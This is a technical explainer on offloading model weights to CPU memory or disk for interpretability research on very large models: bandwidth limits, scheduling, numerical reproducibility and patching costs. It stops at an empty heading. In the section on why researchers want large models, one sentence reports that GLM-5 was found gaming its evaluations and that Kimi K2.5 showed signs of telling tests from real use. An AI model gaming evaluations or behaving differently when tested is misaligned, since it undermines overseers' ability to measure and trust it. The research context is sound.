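# Offloading weights to CPU memory or disk to study very large models on small hardware

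## Running a model that does not fit in GPU memory

Offloading is a way to run a neural network whose weights do not fit in the memory of the processor that computes with them. Large language models normally run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel and have a modest amount of very fast memory. When a model is too big for that memory, offloading software keeps most of it in the computer's main memory (CPU memory) or on disk and uses it from there a piece at a time. This is slower, but it lets a researcher with a single GPU run a model of several hundred billion parameters that would otherwise need ten or twenty GPUs.

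The slowdown from offloading depends on how often the weights must be copied to the GPU. With one GPU, some studies of a 671-billion-parameter model finish in minutes, while others would take a week to produce a single answer.

### What has to fit

A language model is stored as a long list of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which are divided into a stack of layers. The computer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through the layers in order. Each layer combines its own weights with the output of the layer below to produce a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but each prompt produces different activations, which researchers read and edit to study how a model works internally.

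*Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani, 2026) describes the two phases into which engineers usually divide text generation. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first new token. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, with one forward pass per token. During prefill, every layer stores two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values. Decode reuses this KV cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text at each step, but each new token still needs the weights of every layer.

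Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts (MoE). Each MoE layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in each MoE layer. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic per token but does little to reduce memory use, because a few thousand tokens processed together will use most of the experts.

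The memory a model needs is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. Researchers mostly use 16-bit formats (FP16 and bf16), which take two bytes per weight, though some developers publish weights in 8-bit formats, which take one. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in an 8-bit format and occupies 642 GB, according to *Large Model Inference*, part of the documentation for lmprobe, a Python library for studying activations. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post introducing a tool for reading activations on GPU clusters, lists two larger models with downloadable weights: GLM-5, with 745 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion. The table adds Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest non-MoE model of an earlier generation. The last column gives the number of 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the weights alone, not activations or the KV cache.

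| Model | Parameters | At one byte each | At two bytes each | 80 GB GPUs to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 810 GB | 6 or 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 1,342 GB | 9 or 17 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 745 GB | 1,490 GB | 10 or 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1,000 billion | 1,000 GB | 2,000 GB | 13 or 25 |

The data-centre cards that well-funded academic labs tend to have, Nvidia's A100 and H100, have 80 GB of memory each. The RTX 5090, a good consumer card, has 32 GB. In practice clusters need some spare memory, and *vLLM-Lens* reports running GLM-5 on twenty H100s and Kimi K2.5 on sixteen.

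### Why researchers want the large ones

Offloading is mostly needed by people who want to study the internals of a very large model, since companies that want to serve one buy the GPUs. These researchers have been studying much smaller models than the ones available to them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *NNsight and NDIF*. They took the 411 references of a recent survey of interpretability research and excluded other surveys, papers on closed or custom models, and anything from before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model it covered and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Better open models were available by February 2023, but in 60.6% of the papers since then, the largest model scored under 40%. The median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model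 under study in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

That is a count of one survey's reference list, with some MMLU scores filled in from models of similar size. It can't be used to determine whether a lab chose a small model because it lacked hardware or because a small model suited the question. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest only that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the cause. They also offer a remedy, a shared service (NDIF) that keeps large models loaded on a cluster and runs researchers' experiments on them remotely.

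The count is now two years old and there seems to be no newer one, but later papers describe the same problem. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says experiments on the largest open models are too expensive for most academic labs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says much of the field still uses simplified tasks and small models, which make good controlled testbeds but whose lessons may not carry over. There is at least one reported case of this. According to *vLLM-Lens*, researchers in 2026 found GLM-5 gaming its evaluations and found signs that Kimi K2.5 distinguishes tests from real use. They did not find the same in smaller models, so a study limited to models that fit on one GPU would have missed both behaviors.

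The alternatives to offloading are renting enough GPUs to hold the model or using a shared service. Rented clusters are fast. *vLLM-Lens* reports scoring three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with DeepSeek V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter model, in under three and a half minutes on sixteen H100s. For shared services, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points to NDIF in the United States and its European counterpart eDIF, which give free access to the internals of widely used models. NDIF hosts only a selection of models, so researchers who need a different one have to find their own hardware. Offloading requires only a machine with a GPU and a large enough disk, so researchers can do it without a grant or a host's permission.

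### How fast the weights can travel

Once the weights are stored outside the GPU, the speed of the connection matters more than the speed of the chip. An RTX 5090 reads its own memory at 1,792 GB/s, over 512 data lines that each carry 28 billion bits a second. An ordinary desktop reads its CPU memory at about 90 GB/s, over two channels of DDR5-5600 (server boards have eight or twelve channels and are correspondingly faster). The PCIe link between CPU memory and the GPU carries at most 63 GB/s each way with sixteen fifth-generation lanes. A solid-state drive (SSD) usually gets four of those lanes, which limits it to about 16 GB/s, and most drives are well below that.

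| Where the bytes come from | Ceiling | Time to read DeepSeek-V3's 642 GB once, at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (RTX 5090) | 1,792 GB/s | 0.4 seconds (if it could fit) |
| CPU memory (desktop, two channels) | 90 GB/s | 7 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0 link, sixteen lanes | 63 GB/s | 10 seconds |
| SSD on four PCIe 5.0 lanes | 16 GB/s | 41 seconds |

Real transfers are slower than these ceilings, sometimes by a lot. Sugiura and colleagues timed the copying of single layers from CPU memory to an RTX 5090 over a PCIe 5.0 link. They tested OPT-30B and OPT-66B, older Meta models whose layers take up about 1.2 and 2.0 GB in FP16. A layer of OPT-30B took 28.2 milliseconds to copy from pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can copy from it directly. The same layer took 79.8 milliseconds from ordinary memory. These times correspond to roughly 43 GB/s and 16 GB/s,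 and the rates for OPT-66B were nearly identical. Pinning the memory, which is a single software setting, made the transfers almost three times as fast.

Disk loading speeds are harder to establish. The developer of fpwap, another Python library for extracting activations on one GPU, reports streaming all 803 GB of Llama 3.1 405B from an SSD in just under twelve minutes, an average of 1.12 GB/s. That time includes computation, so the drive can read at least that fast. The lmprobe documentation gives about 18 seconds to load one MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3, which is a little over 10 GB on disk. This works out to about 0.6 GB/s, a small fraction of what a modern SSD can deliver. Part of the difference is probably processing, since the library expands the 8-bit weights to bf16 and packs hundreds of separate expert tensors into one block as it loads them. The documentation doesn't identify the drive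 or the machine, so the 18 seconds is best treated as one developer's experience, and a pessimistic figure for anyone with a fast disk and well-tuned code.

### How Accelerate places and moves the layers

Most researchers encounter offloading through Accelerate, a library from Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of open models. Loading a model with Accelerate takes one extra argument in the code, which triggers several steps described in Hugging Face's *Handling big models*.

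PyTorch, the standard neural network framework, usually loads a model by building it with random weights and then reading the real weights from disk, so two full copies briefly exist in memory. A model with six billion 32-bit parameters therefore needs 48 GB instead of 24 GB. To avoid this, Accelerate first builds an empty model that records the shape of each weight but stores no values.

From those shapes, Accelerate works out the size of each layer and builds a device map, which assigns every part of the model to a place. It fills the GPU first, then CPU memory, then disk. According to Hugging Face's *Working with large models*, the map leaves enough room on the first GPU for the largest layer stored in CPU memory, and enough room in CPU memory for the largest layer stored on disk, so that each of these layers can be loaded when it is needed. Accelerate then reads the real weights file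 by file and sends each to its assigned place, so loading never needs more CPU memory than the size of the largest file. The automatic map can assign more to CPU memory than the system can spare, and Hugging Face recommends fixing the resulting crashes by moving a few parts to disk by hand.

The last step is to attach hooks, small functions that Accelerate runs just before and after each layer. Before a layer runs, its hook moves the inputs to the GPU and copies the weights there, either directly from CPU memory or from disk through CPU memory. After the layer runs, the hook clears the weights from the GPU to make room for the next layer. It doesn't need to copy them back because the originals are still in CPU memory or on disk. Researchers can use the model like any other PyTorch model, and code for an experiment on a small model will often run unchanged.

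Two limits of this design matter for research. The hooks fetch a layer's weights only when the layer needs them, so the GPU is idle during the copy and the link is idle during the computation. Accelerate also supports offloading only for inference, and it runs most of the computation in a mode that discards what PyTorch would need to calculate gradients, so studies that depend on gradients need another method.

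Weights that stay on the GPU add no transfer time. When a 40 GB model runs on a 32 GB card, most of it can stay there, but almost all of a much larger model has to be copied to the GPU on every forward pass. For example, one MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 22 GB of GPU memory in bf16, so a 32 GB card has to keep most of its space free for the layer in use. When the weights are on disk, the computer reads them again on every pass, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

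### Moving the weights or moving the work

Accelerate is an example of weight streaming, where the software copies the weights to the GPU just before use and the GPU does the arithmetic. The alternative is CPU computation, in which the weights stay in CPU memory and the CPU does the arithmetic. Only the activations then cross the PCIe link, and they are tiny for a single token.

Computing a layer on the CPU can take less time than copying its weights to the GPU and computing it there, even though the GPU is much faster. Sugiura and colleagues timed individual layers on a desktop machine and found the GPU more than a hundred times faster than the CPU, and sometimes more than a thousand times faster in prefill. In prefill, copying the weights to the GPU was faster in most cases, because a long prompt requires a lot of arithmetic per weight. In decode, computing on the CPU was faster, because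 the CPU finished a layer in less time than the link needed to deliver that layer to the GPU.

Decoding can be faster on the CPU than on a GPU with offloaded weights. Decoding one token uses each weight about once, so there is little arithmetic for the GPU to speed up, and most of the time goes into reading the weights from memory. A desktop CPU reads them over its own memory channels at up to 90 GB/s, while the GPU receives them over the PCIe link at 43 GB/s. With Accelerate on OPT-30B, the transfers took about 98% of decode time, so a faster GPU could have saved at most the remaining 2%.

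Sugiura and colleagues' scheduler keeps as many layers as it can on the GPU permanently and divides the rest into blocks. While the CPU computes the first layers of a block, the scheduler copies the later ones to the GPU in the background. OPT-30B ran 3.5 times as fast as under Accelerate, and 99.6% of the transfer time overlapped with computation. But Llama 2 70B nearly filled the machine's 128 GB of CPU memory, the timings became erratic, and almost none of the transfer time overlapped with computation. With a short prompt, the scheduler was slower than a simple fixed split between CPU and GPU. Sugiura and colleagues cite several earlier systems that also split the work between the two processors, and hybrid engines of this kind can also run giant MoE models on one machine.

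### What a run costs

All of this reduces to a rule of thumb. Let *B* be the bytes that must travel each time the model's weights go through the processor, *W* the bandwidth of the slowest link on their way, *P* the number of times they have to make the trip, and *A* the time for the arithmetic itself. Then the total time is roughly

T ≈ P × (B / W) + A

The ratio *B/W* is the time for one pass over the weights, in which all the weights a computation needs go through the processor, from the first layer to the last. The sum describes software like Accelerate, which alternates between copying and computing. If the two overlap perfectly, the total time is the larger of the two terms, which is the approximation Sugiura and colleagues use in their scheduler. The sum is never more than twice the larger term, so the choice between them hardly matters when planning a study. The rule also holds for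 computation on the CPU, where *W* is the bandwidth of the CPU's own memory.

The hardware fixes *B/W*. For DeepSeek-V3 at lmprobe's rate, it is 61 layers times 18 seconds, or about 18 minutes. The true figure is slightly lower because the model's first three layers contain no experts and load faster. A server with all 642 GB in pinned CPU memory and a PCIe 5.0 link at the measured 43 GB/s would need about 15 seconds. The researcher controls *P*, which can differ by a factor of a thousand between two programs that compute exactly the same thing.

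Suppose a researcher wants to run 20,000 prompts through DeepSeek-V3 and save some activations. The GPU cannot process them all at once, so the program splits them into batches of, say, 16, which gives 1,250 batches. Accelerate's hooks reload every layer for each batch's forward pass. At 18 minutes per batch, the loading alone takes about 16 days.

The layer-by-layer schedule makes layers the outer loop and batches the inner loop. The program loads layer 0, runs all 1,250 batches through it, and stores the results. It then discards layer 0, loads layer 1, and runs the stored results through that. The program reads each layer from disk only once, so loading takes 18 minutes instead of 16 days. The results should be the same, because no prompt's activations depend on any other prompt and each layer needs only the output of the layer below.

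The layer-by-layer schedule has to store intermediate results, whose total size is the number of prompts times tokens per prompt times activations per token times bytes per number. For 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 8,192 activations per token at two bytes each, that is 21 GB. This fits in an ordinary desktop's CPU memory, where fpwap keeps it. Both fpwap and lmprobe are built around this schedule. fpwap's developer compared it with the Accelerate approach on Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run both ways, and found it about seven times faster with 1,024 prompts. The advantage should grow with the size of the model and the number of batches, but the developer could not make the same comparison on the 70-billion-parameter model. Its 141 GB of weights did not fit in the machine's 128 GB of CPU memory, so Accelerate's CPU offloading could not run.

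With *P* down to one, the sample size affects only *A*. According to the lmprobe documentation, 20,000 prompts therefore take roughly the same time as 100, which is a little optimistic. Spread over 20,000 prompts, 18 seconds of loading per layer is 0.9 milliseconds per prompt, so the claim holds only if the GPU processes each prompt in well under a millisecond per layer. In fpwap's longest measured run, 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 17 minutes, or 1.3 milliseconds per prompt per layer. A run a tenth that size took about two minutes. The time grew nearly in proportion to the number of prompts, so by then arithmetic rather than loading was the main limit on speed. This comparison is rough because only the longer run fetched weights in advance. For DeepSeek-V3, 20,000 short prompts might take two or three times as long as 100, and long prompts more.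 The job would still take an hour or so, compared with over two weeks for the naive program.

### Passes that have to wait for each other

The layer-by-layer schedule works because all the inputs exist before the run starts. But when a model generates text, each new token is an input to the next pass, so that pass cannot begin until the previous one has finished the last layer. No reordering of the work can merge these dependent passes. An answer of 512 tokens therefore takes 512 passes, one in prefill and 511 in decode. If all of DeepSeek-V3 is read from disk on every pass, at 18 minutes a pass, the answer takes about six and a half days.

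Moving all the weights on every pass is impractical for generating text. During decoding, each token uses only a few experts in each layer, so a program can fetch only those experts or run them on the CPU, where they are already stored. Either method moves far fewer bytes per token, which reduces *B* but leaves *P* at 512. For simplicity, the running example in the table assumes that every pass moves all the weights.

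| Task with DeepSeek-V3, 18 minutes per pass | Passes over the weights | Time spent loading |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations for 20,000 prompts, reloading for each batch of 16 | 1,250 | about 16 days |
| Read activations for 20,000 prompts, layer by layer | 1 | 18 minutes |
| Generate one answer of 512 tokens | 512 | 6.5 days |
| Generate 1,000 answers of 512 tokens together, layer by layer | 512 | 6.5 days |

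The last two rows have the same loading time because a program can run the first decode step for all thousand answers through layer 0, then layer 1, and so on, before starting the second step. The weights are loaded no more often than they would be for one answer. The arithmetic and the KV cache still grow with the number of answers, and the cache has to be stored somewhere.

Dependent passes also occur outside text generation, usually in small numbers. In an example from fpwap's documentation, a first run over the dataset finds the main directions along which the activations vary, and a second run pushes the activations along one of those directions to see what changes. The second run needs the result of the first, so the study takes two passes. At lmprobe's rate, that means 37 minutes of loading, whether the study uses a hundred prompts or several thousand. An experimenter who looks at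 each result before choosing the next intervention needs a new pass every time, and twenty rounds take about six hours even with one prompt per round.

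## Whether an offloaded model computes the same numbers

An offloaded model produces the same output as one held entirely in GPU memory if the software changes only where the weights are stored before the GPU uses them. The time estimates so far are based on identical output, but many offloading tools also run some layers on the CPU, compress the weights or postpone part of the computation. The resulting errors range from a change in the last digit of an activation to an entirely different set of activations.

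### Streaming weights to the same GPU code

Weight streaming copies the weights without altering them. When Accelerate's hook loads a layer, the GPU multiplies the same numbers with the same program as it would if the layer were already in its memory. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that generates text on one GPU with the weights in CPU memory and on disk. Its schedule reorders the work across batches and layers but, according to the paper, does not relax any of the computation.

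An offloaded model is guaranteed to compute the same numbers only if a GPU returns the same output whenever it gets the same inputs, and it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports multiplying the same two bf16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and getting the same bits every time. According to the post, the forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first.

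Weight streaming is exact if the GPU model, software versions, number format and batches all stay the same. For example, lmprobe works in bf16, so its DeepSeek-V3 activations should match those of another bf16 run under the same conditions, but may differ slightly from those of an engine that does its arithmetic in 8 bits.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101. Bf16 keeps eight binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Processors usually keep running totals in a longer format, which reduces the error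 but doesn't eliminate it. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

GPU programs choose the order in which they add numbers partly by the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can add up whole rows by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum between several cores and combine their partial totals. Multiplying one row alone can therefore give a slightly different answer from multiplying the same row as part of a batch, although each answer is exactly repeatable.

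On an ordinary server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the same prompt can produce different text at different times. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The server used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so should produce one answer, but it produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

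Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the GPU programs to add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. That slowdown is serious for a company serving users but minor for a researcher who streams weights. In the OPT-30B runs under Accelerate, 60% slower arithmetic would add only about 1% to decode time. A researcher working alone can also use a simpler fix and keep the batch size and padding constant and record them, so in this respect an offloaded model on a private machine is easier to reproduce than a fast one on a shared server.

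Several groups have since built on this work. Later the same month, LMSYS added deterministic inference to SGLang, a widely used inference server (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures changes in token probabilities instead of in the generated text, which detects differences too small to change a word. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the changed tokens to places where the top two scores nearly tie, and examines fine-tuning as a remedy.

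*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses differences in results between GPU models, which accumulate sums in different ways. Its method, ReproFuse, makes the order of addition depend only on the dimensions of the problem. Without such a method, results from an RTX 5090 at home and a rented H100 can't be expected to agree to the last digit.

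### When the CPU does the arithmetic

Computing on the CPU uses the same weights but different code. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an engine that runs MoE experts on the CPU and most of the rest of the model on the GPU. Its CPU code has two versions, written for different sets of Intel instructions. The AMX version multiplies whole tiles of numbers at once and suits long prompts. The engine switches to the lighter AVX-512 version when an expert has four or fewer tokens to process. A token that the model generates during decode will therefore often go through different instructions from the same token read back later as part of a prompt.

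The CPU and GPU results are both roundings of the same exact sum, so neither is the correct one. Chen and colleagues describe their 16-bit version as full-accuracy, which is fair in that it leaves nothing out. But their accuracy tests only compare settings of their own engine, so they don't measure how far the CPU's activations are from a GPU's. There is no obvious reason for this gap to be much larger than the one caused by changing the batch size, since both come from reordered sums, but a researcher who depends on it being small should measure it.

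### Compression and postponed experts

Many offloading tools also quantize the weights, storing them in fewer bits so there is less data to move. FlexGen, by Sheng and colleagues, has an option to quantize both the weights and the KV cache to 4 bits. OPT-175B is 325 GB in FP16, and their machine had 208 GB of CPU memory, so quantization let them keep the whole model off the disk.

The FlexGen paper reports negligible accuracy loss from compressing weights to four bits, which is plausible for average scores, but individual weights change a lot. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. If a program spreads these evenly over the range of a group of weights, the rounding error can be as large as a thirtieth of that range, far more than reordering a sum normally causes. A researcher can turn off compression and still use FlexGen's offloading schedule.

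KTransformers can also store its experts in INT4, a 4-bit integer format. In addition, it has an approximation called Expert Deferral, which changes the computation itself. In a normal MoE model, the GPU can't start on the next layer until the CPU has finished the experts for the current one, so each processor spends time waiting for the other. Expert Deferral ranks the eight experts that DeepSeek-V3 chooses for a token by the scores the model gave them. The top few run immediately. The engine computes the others while the GPU is already working on the next layer, and adds their output one layer late:

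output of layer *k* = input + shared experts + immediate experts of layer *k* + deferred experts of layer *k* − 1

This can work because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a late contribution still reaches the remaining layers. The engine defers nothing in the last layer, because no layer follows it, and uses deferral only during decoding.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect on LiveBench, a collection of tasks in six categories, using a quantized DeepSeek-V3 and averaging ten runs. They compared deferring the six lowest-ranked of the eight experts, their default for the INT4 model, with skipping those six entirely. The changes in the table are relative to the baseline score, so a fall of 0.5% from 66.4 is about a third of a point.

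| LiveBench category | Baseline score | Six experts deferred | Six experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68.8 | −0.6% | −15.9% |
| Data analysis | 57.8 | +1.0% | −38.5% |
| Instruction following | 82.6 | −0.2% | −2.2% |
| Language | 46.3 | +0.5% | −3.0% |
| Math | 71.7 | −1.6% | −11.9% |
| Reasoning | 71.5 | −1.6% | −11.2% |
| Average | 66.4 | −0.5% | −13.3% |

The deferred experts clearly still contribute to the output. The average slightly understates the losses in math and reasoning because gains in data analysis and language offset them, but DeepSeek-V3's scores on four other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Deferring all eight experts lowered the LiveBench average by 6.7%.

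With six experts deferred, the activations after layer 30 lack most of layer 30's expert output and contain layer 29's instead. An experiment could therefore attribute a behavior to layer 30 when layer 29 produced it. The engine doesn't defer experts when it processes prompts, so a probe trained on prompt activations would also receive a different mixture of expert outputs when applied to generated text. Benchmark scores can't reveal these changes. Interpretability studies should set the number of deferred experts to zero, which takes one line in the engine's configuration file.

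### What a rewritten engine can get wrong

Engines like KTransformers replace large parts of the standard code, and each replacement can introduce a bug. *DeepSeek V4 Flash MXFP4 proof-of-life on a single GB10/GX10*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, documents this risk unusually well. It describes a C++ engine written from scratch to run DeepSeek V4 Flash, an MoE model with 43 layers, on one GB10, a small machine whose CPU and GPU share 128 GB of memory. The engine keeps frequently used experts in memory and reads the rest from disk.

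At first the engine produced noise. The developer compared every intermediate result with a reference version in Python, layer by layer, and found several mistakes. The code had swapped two of the weight matrices in each expert, which made the experts' output almost unrelated to the reference. It also used the wrong formula to encode the positions of tokens in a long text. This second bug was subtler because the affected numbers still had a cosine similarity of 0.921 with the reference, where 1 means that both point in exactly the same direction.

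After the fixes, the developer fed both engines the same text and compared their logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. The highest-scoring token matched in all 8 cases. The cosine similarity of the logits was between 0.9994 and 0.9999, and the largest absolute error was between 0.6 and 1.1.

Those results are weaker than they look. Eight matches out of eight are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an engine that picks the wrong token up to 31% of the time. A cosine of 0.9994 means the error is about 3.5% as large as the logits, and an error of 1.1 in one logit changes that token's odds by a factor of three. Only three of the five test prompts produced intelligible text. The port is an achievement on a machine of that size, but it isn't yet accurate enough to measure small effects.

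The same post has some good evidence that streaming weights doesn't change a model's outputs. Once the arithmetic was working, the developer froze that code and rewrote the part that fetches experts from disk, and the outputs stayed bit-identical. The earlier errors came from rewriting the model's arithmetic.

### Which studies small errors can harm

Greedy generation is the most sensitive to small numerical differences, because one changed token becomes part of the input for every later one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend (the code that computes attention in each layer) within a single engine, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a low-overhead correction that narrows the gap between formats but does not guarantee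 identical outputs. A study that compares two sets of answers, such as those from before and after an intervention, should produce both with the same setup. For a study of activations, it is safer to save the text once and read the activations from that fixed text.

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures how much the output changes. Many of these changes are close to zero, so rounding can distort them. In bf16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a logit is around 20, a patching effect of 0.05 will either disappear or show up as 0.125. Converting the last layer's output to 32 bits before computing the logits fixes this problem and takes almost no extra time or memory, but it can't remove errors from earlier layers.

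Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, have similar problems. Computing them means multiplying backward through all the layers, so errors build up. Researchers often add up many large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, and the error can then be as large as the sum. FP16 also can't represent nonzero magnitudes below about 0.00000006, so very small gradients become zero, whereas bf16 has a much wider range.

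Average scores are much more robust, because rounding corrects some answers while making others wrong. On a 1,000-question test where a model scores 80%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, which would hide the whole effect of Expert Deferral.

A new engine's default settings can distort results more than its rounding does. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varied by 16.6 points across five engines. Some of that variation came from numerical drift and some from default settings that a user could have corrected. Limits on answer length matter even more. In Verma's own test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.2% on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with a limit of 256. People who offload are especially likely to set the limit too low, because every extra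 token requires another pass over the weights.

### Checking a setup against a reference

The comparison from the GB10 port works for any offloaded model, and it is cheap at a larger scale. The reference outputs can come from a short run on rented GPUs that hold the whole model, or from a smaller model in the same family that fits on the researcher's own GPU and can run with and without offloading. A smaller model tests the software but not the large model's weights.

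Twenty prompts of 128 tokens give 2,560 positions to compare. Because the text is fixed in advance, the check takes one layer-by-layer pass, with about 18 minutes of loading for DeepSeek-V3. The researcher compares the top tokens and measures the largest logit error at each position, and compares the activations after each layer. A sudden jump in activation error from one layer to the next shows where a bug is. Rounding can explain a mismatched top token if the reference model's top two logits were 0.01 apart, but if they were three apart, something is broken.

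Some useful tests need no reference. Running the same job twice should give bit-identical results, and replacing an activation with its own value should leave the output unchanged. Repeating the study's main measurement at a different batch size gives a rough noise floor, and the researcher shouldn't interpret any effect smaller than that.

### Exact weights on one GPU or 4-bit weights on three

Researchers who can't fit a giant model in GPU memory at its published precision can compress it until it fits or offload it and accept slower runs. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) chose compression in *Reading Between the Dots*. They found that DeepSeek V3 answers some questions, such as sums of two atomic numbers, more accurately when the prompt includes meaningless dots before the answer, and they looked for the intermediate steps in the activations at the dots. They ran a 4-bit version on three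 H200 GPUs, using 110 to 130 GB on each. The 8-bit original would have needed at least five H200s for the weights alone.

They then repeated one analysis with the original 8-bit weights, using the same 1,000 addition prompts. The method, the logit lens, converts activations in the middle of the model into scores for tokens, to see which numbers the model is working with. The main result held, with both numbers to be added among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 63.1% of correctly answered cases with 4-bit weights and 63.6% with the originals. The finer details differed more. Both numbers were in the top two in 34.0% of cases with 4-bit weights and 28.6% with the originals, and the position where the second number showed up most clearly shifted by four tokens, in a prompt with only ten dots.

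Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat every analysis. Their causal evidence comes from experiments on the 4-bit model, in which they copied the KV cache at the dots from one prompt into another. In one experiment, they copied only the positions where the 4-bit model showed a particular number. Such positions probably exist in the original model too, but they might not be the same ones.

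Offloading could have handled much of this with the original weights on one GPU. The 1,000 prompts are fixed, so the logit-lens analysis takes one pass. The cache experiments each use two prompts, but they can also fit in one pass. At each layer, the answer token needs only the keys and values that the two prompts have just produced there, so a program can run all 500 pairs through the model together.

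The 4-bit model is much better while researchers are still trying out prompts, because with offloading every new idea requires another full pass through the model. It is also better for having a model write its own dots, which Brauer and colleagues tested in 1,300 attempts with Kimi K2.5. Researchers can sensibly explore and generate text with the quantized model, then freeze the prompts and run the final measurements on the original weights.

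## Tracing the circuit behind a single prompt

A circuit is the set of internal parts, and the connections between them, through which a model gets from a prompt to its output. Researchers usually trace a circuit on one short prompt, but they run that prompt hundreds or thousands of times with small changes. Tracing can therefore use offloading schedules designed for thousands of prompts. The time this takes depends on how many runs can be processed together each time the weights are loaded.

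### Patching every layer and token in one pass

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It compares this prompt with the same sentence about Oakland, where the answer is "Sacramento". The paper uses a method described below, but pairs like this also suit activation patching. A researcher takes one activation from the Dallas run, puts it into the Oakland run at the same layer and token, and lets the remaining layers finish. The researcher then usually measures a difference of logits, here the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento". If the difference rises, the patched activation carries something the model uses to choose the city. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where that information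 is.

With DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens, the map requires 61 × 20 = 1,220 patched runs. Reloading the model for each run, at 18 minutes a pass, takes about 15 days. All 1,220 runs can instead go through the model as copies of the prompt in one batch, because the researcher knows in advance which activation each run will replace and no run depends on the result of another.

The program first runs both prompts through layer 1. It makes 20 copies of the Oakland activations and, in each copy, replaces a different token's activation with the one from the Dallas run. Then it loads layer 2 and runs the two originals and the 20 copies through it. It makes 20 more copies from the originals' layer 2 activations and patches them the same way. The batch grows by 20 copies per layer until it holds all 1,220. The program loads each layer only once, which takes 18 minutes in total.

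Each copy can start at the layer after its patch, because a patch after layer *n* cannot change anything that happened up to layer *n*. A copy patched after layer 40 is identical to the ordinary Oakland run until then, so it only has to go through the last 21 layers. This halves the arithmetic, from 74,420 layer computations to 36,600. The copies can also skip the tokens before the patch, because each token takes information only from itself and earlier tokens. A patch at the fifteenth token, for example, leaves the first fourteen unchanged. With both savings, the 1,220 copies require about as much arithmetic as 315 complete runs.

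The savings hardly matter for a map this small, because the batch contains only 24,400 tokens even without them. fpwap processed 1.28 million tokens in 17 minutes on a 70-billion-parameter model, and at that speed the batch would take about 20 seconds of arithmetic. The savings matter more for finer maps. DeepSeek-V3 divides attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, into 128 parallel heads. Patching every head at every token requires 156,160 runs, which would take over five years one at a time. A single batch of all these runs would contain 3.1 million tokens and take roughly 40 minutes of arithmetic at fpwap's speed, or 11 minutes with both savings.

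A patching study can also use more than one pair of prompts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a standard test in which the model has to name the person who receives something. With 32 pairs, the layer-and-token map of DeepSeek-V3 requires 39,040 patched runs, which still take only one pass plus a few minutes of arithmetic.

The batch grows from layer to layer and rounding depends on the batch size, so a very small patching effect could be an artifact. The safest baseline is an unpatched copy run through every layer at the same batch size as the patched copies.

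### Searches that depend on their own results

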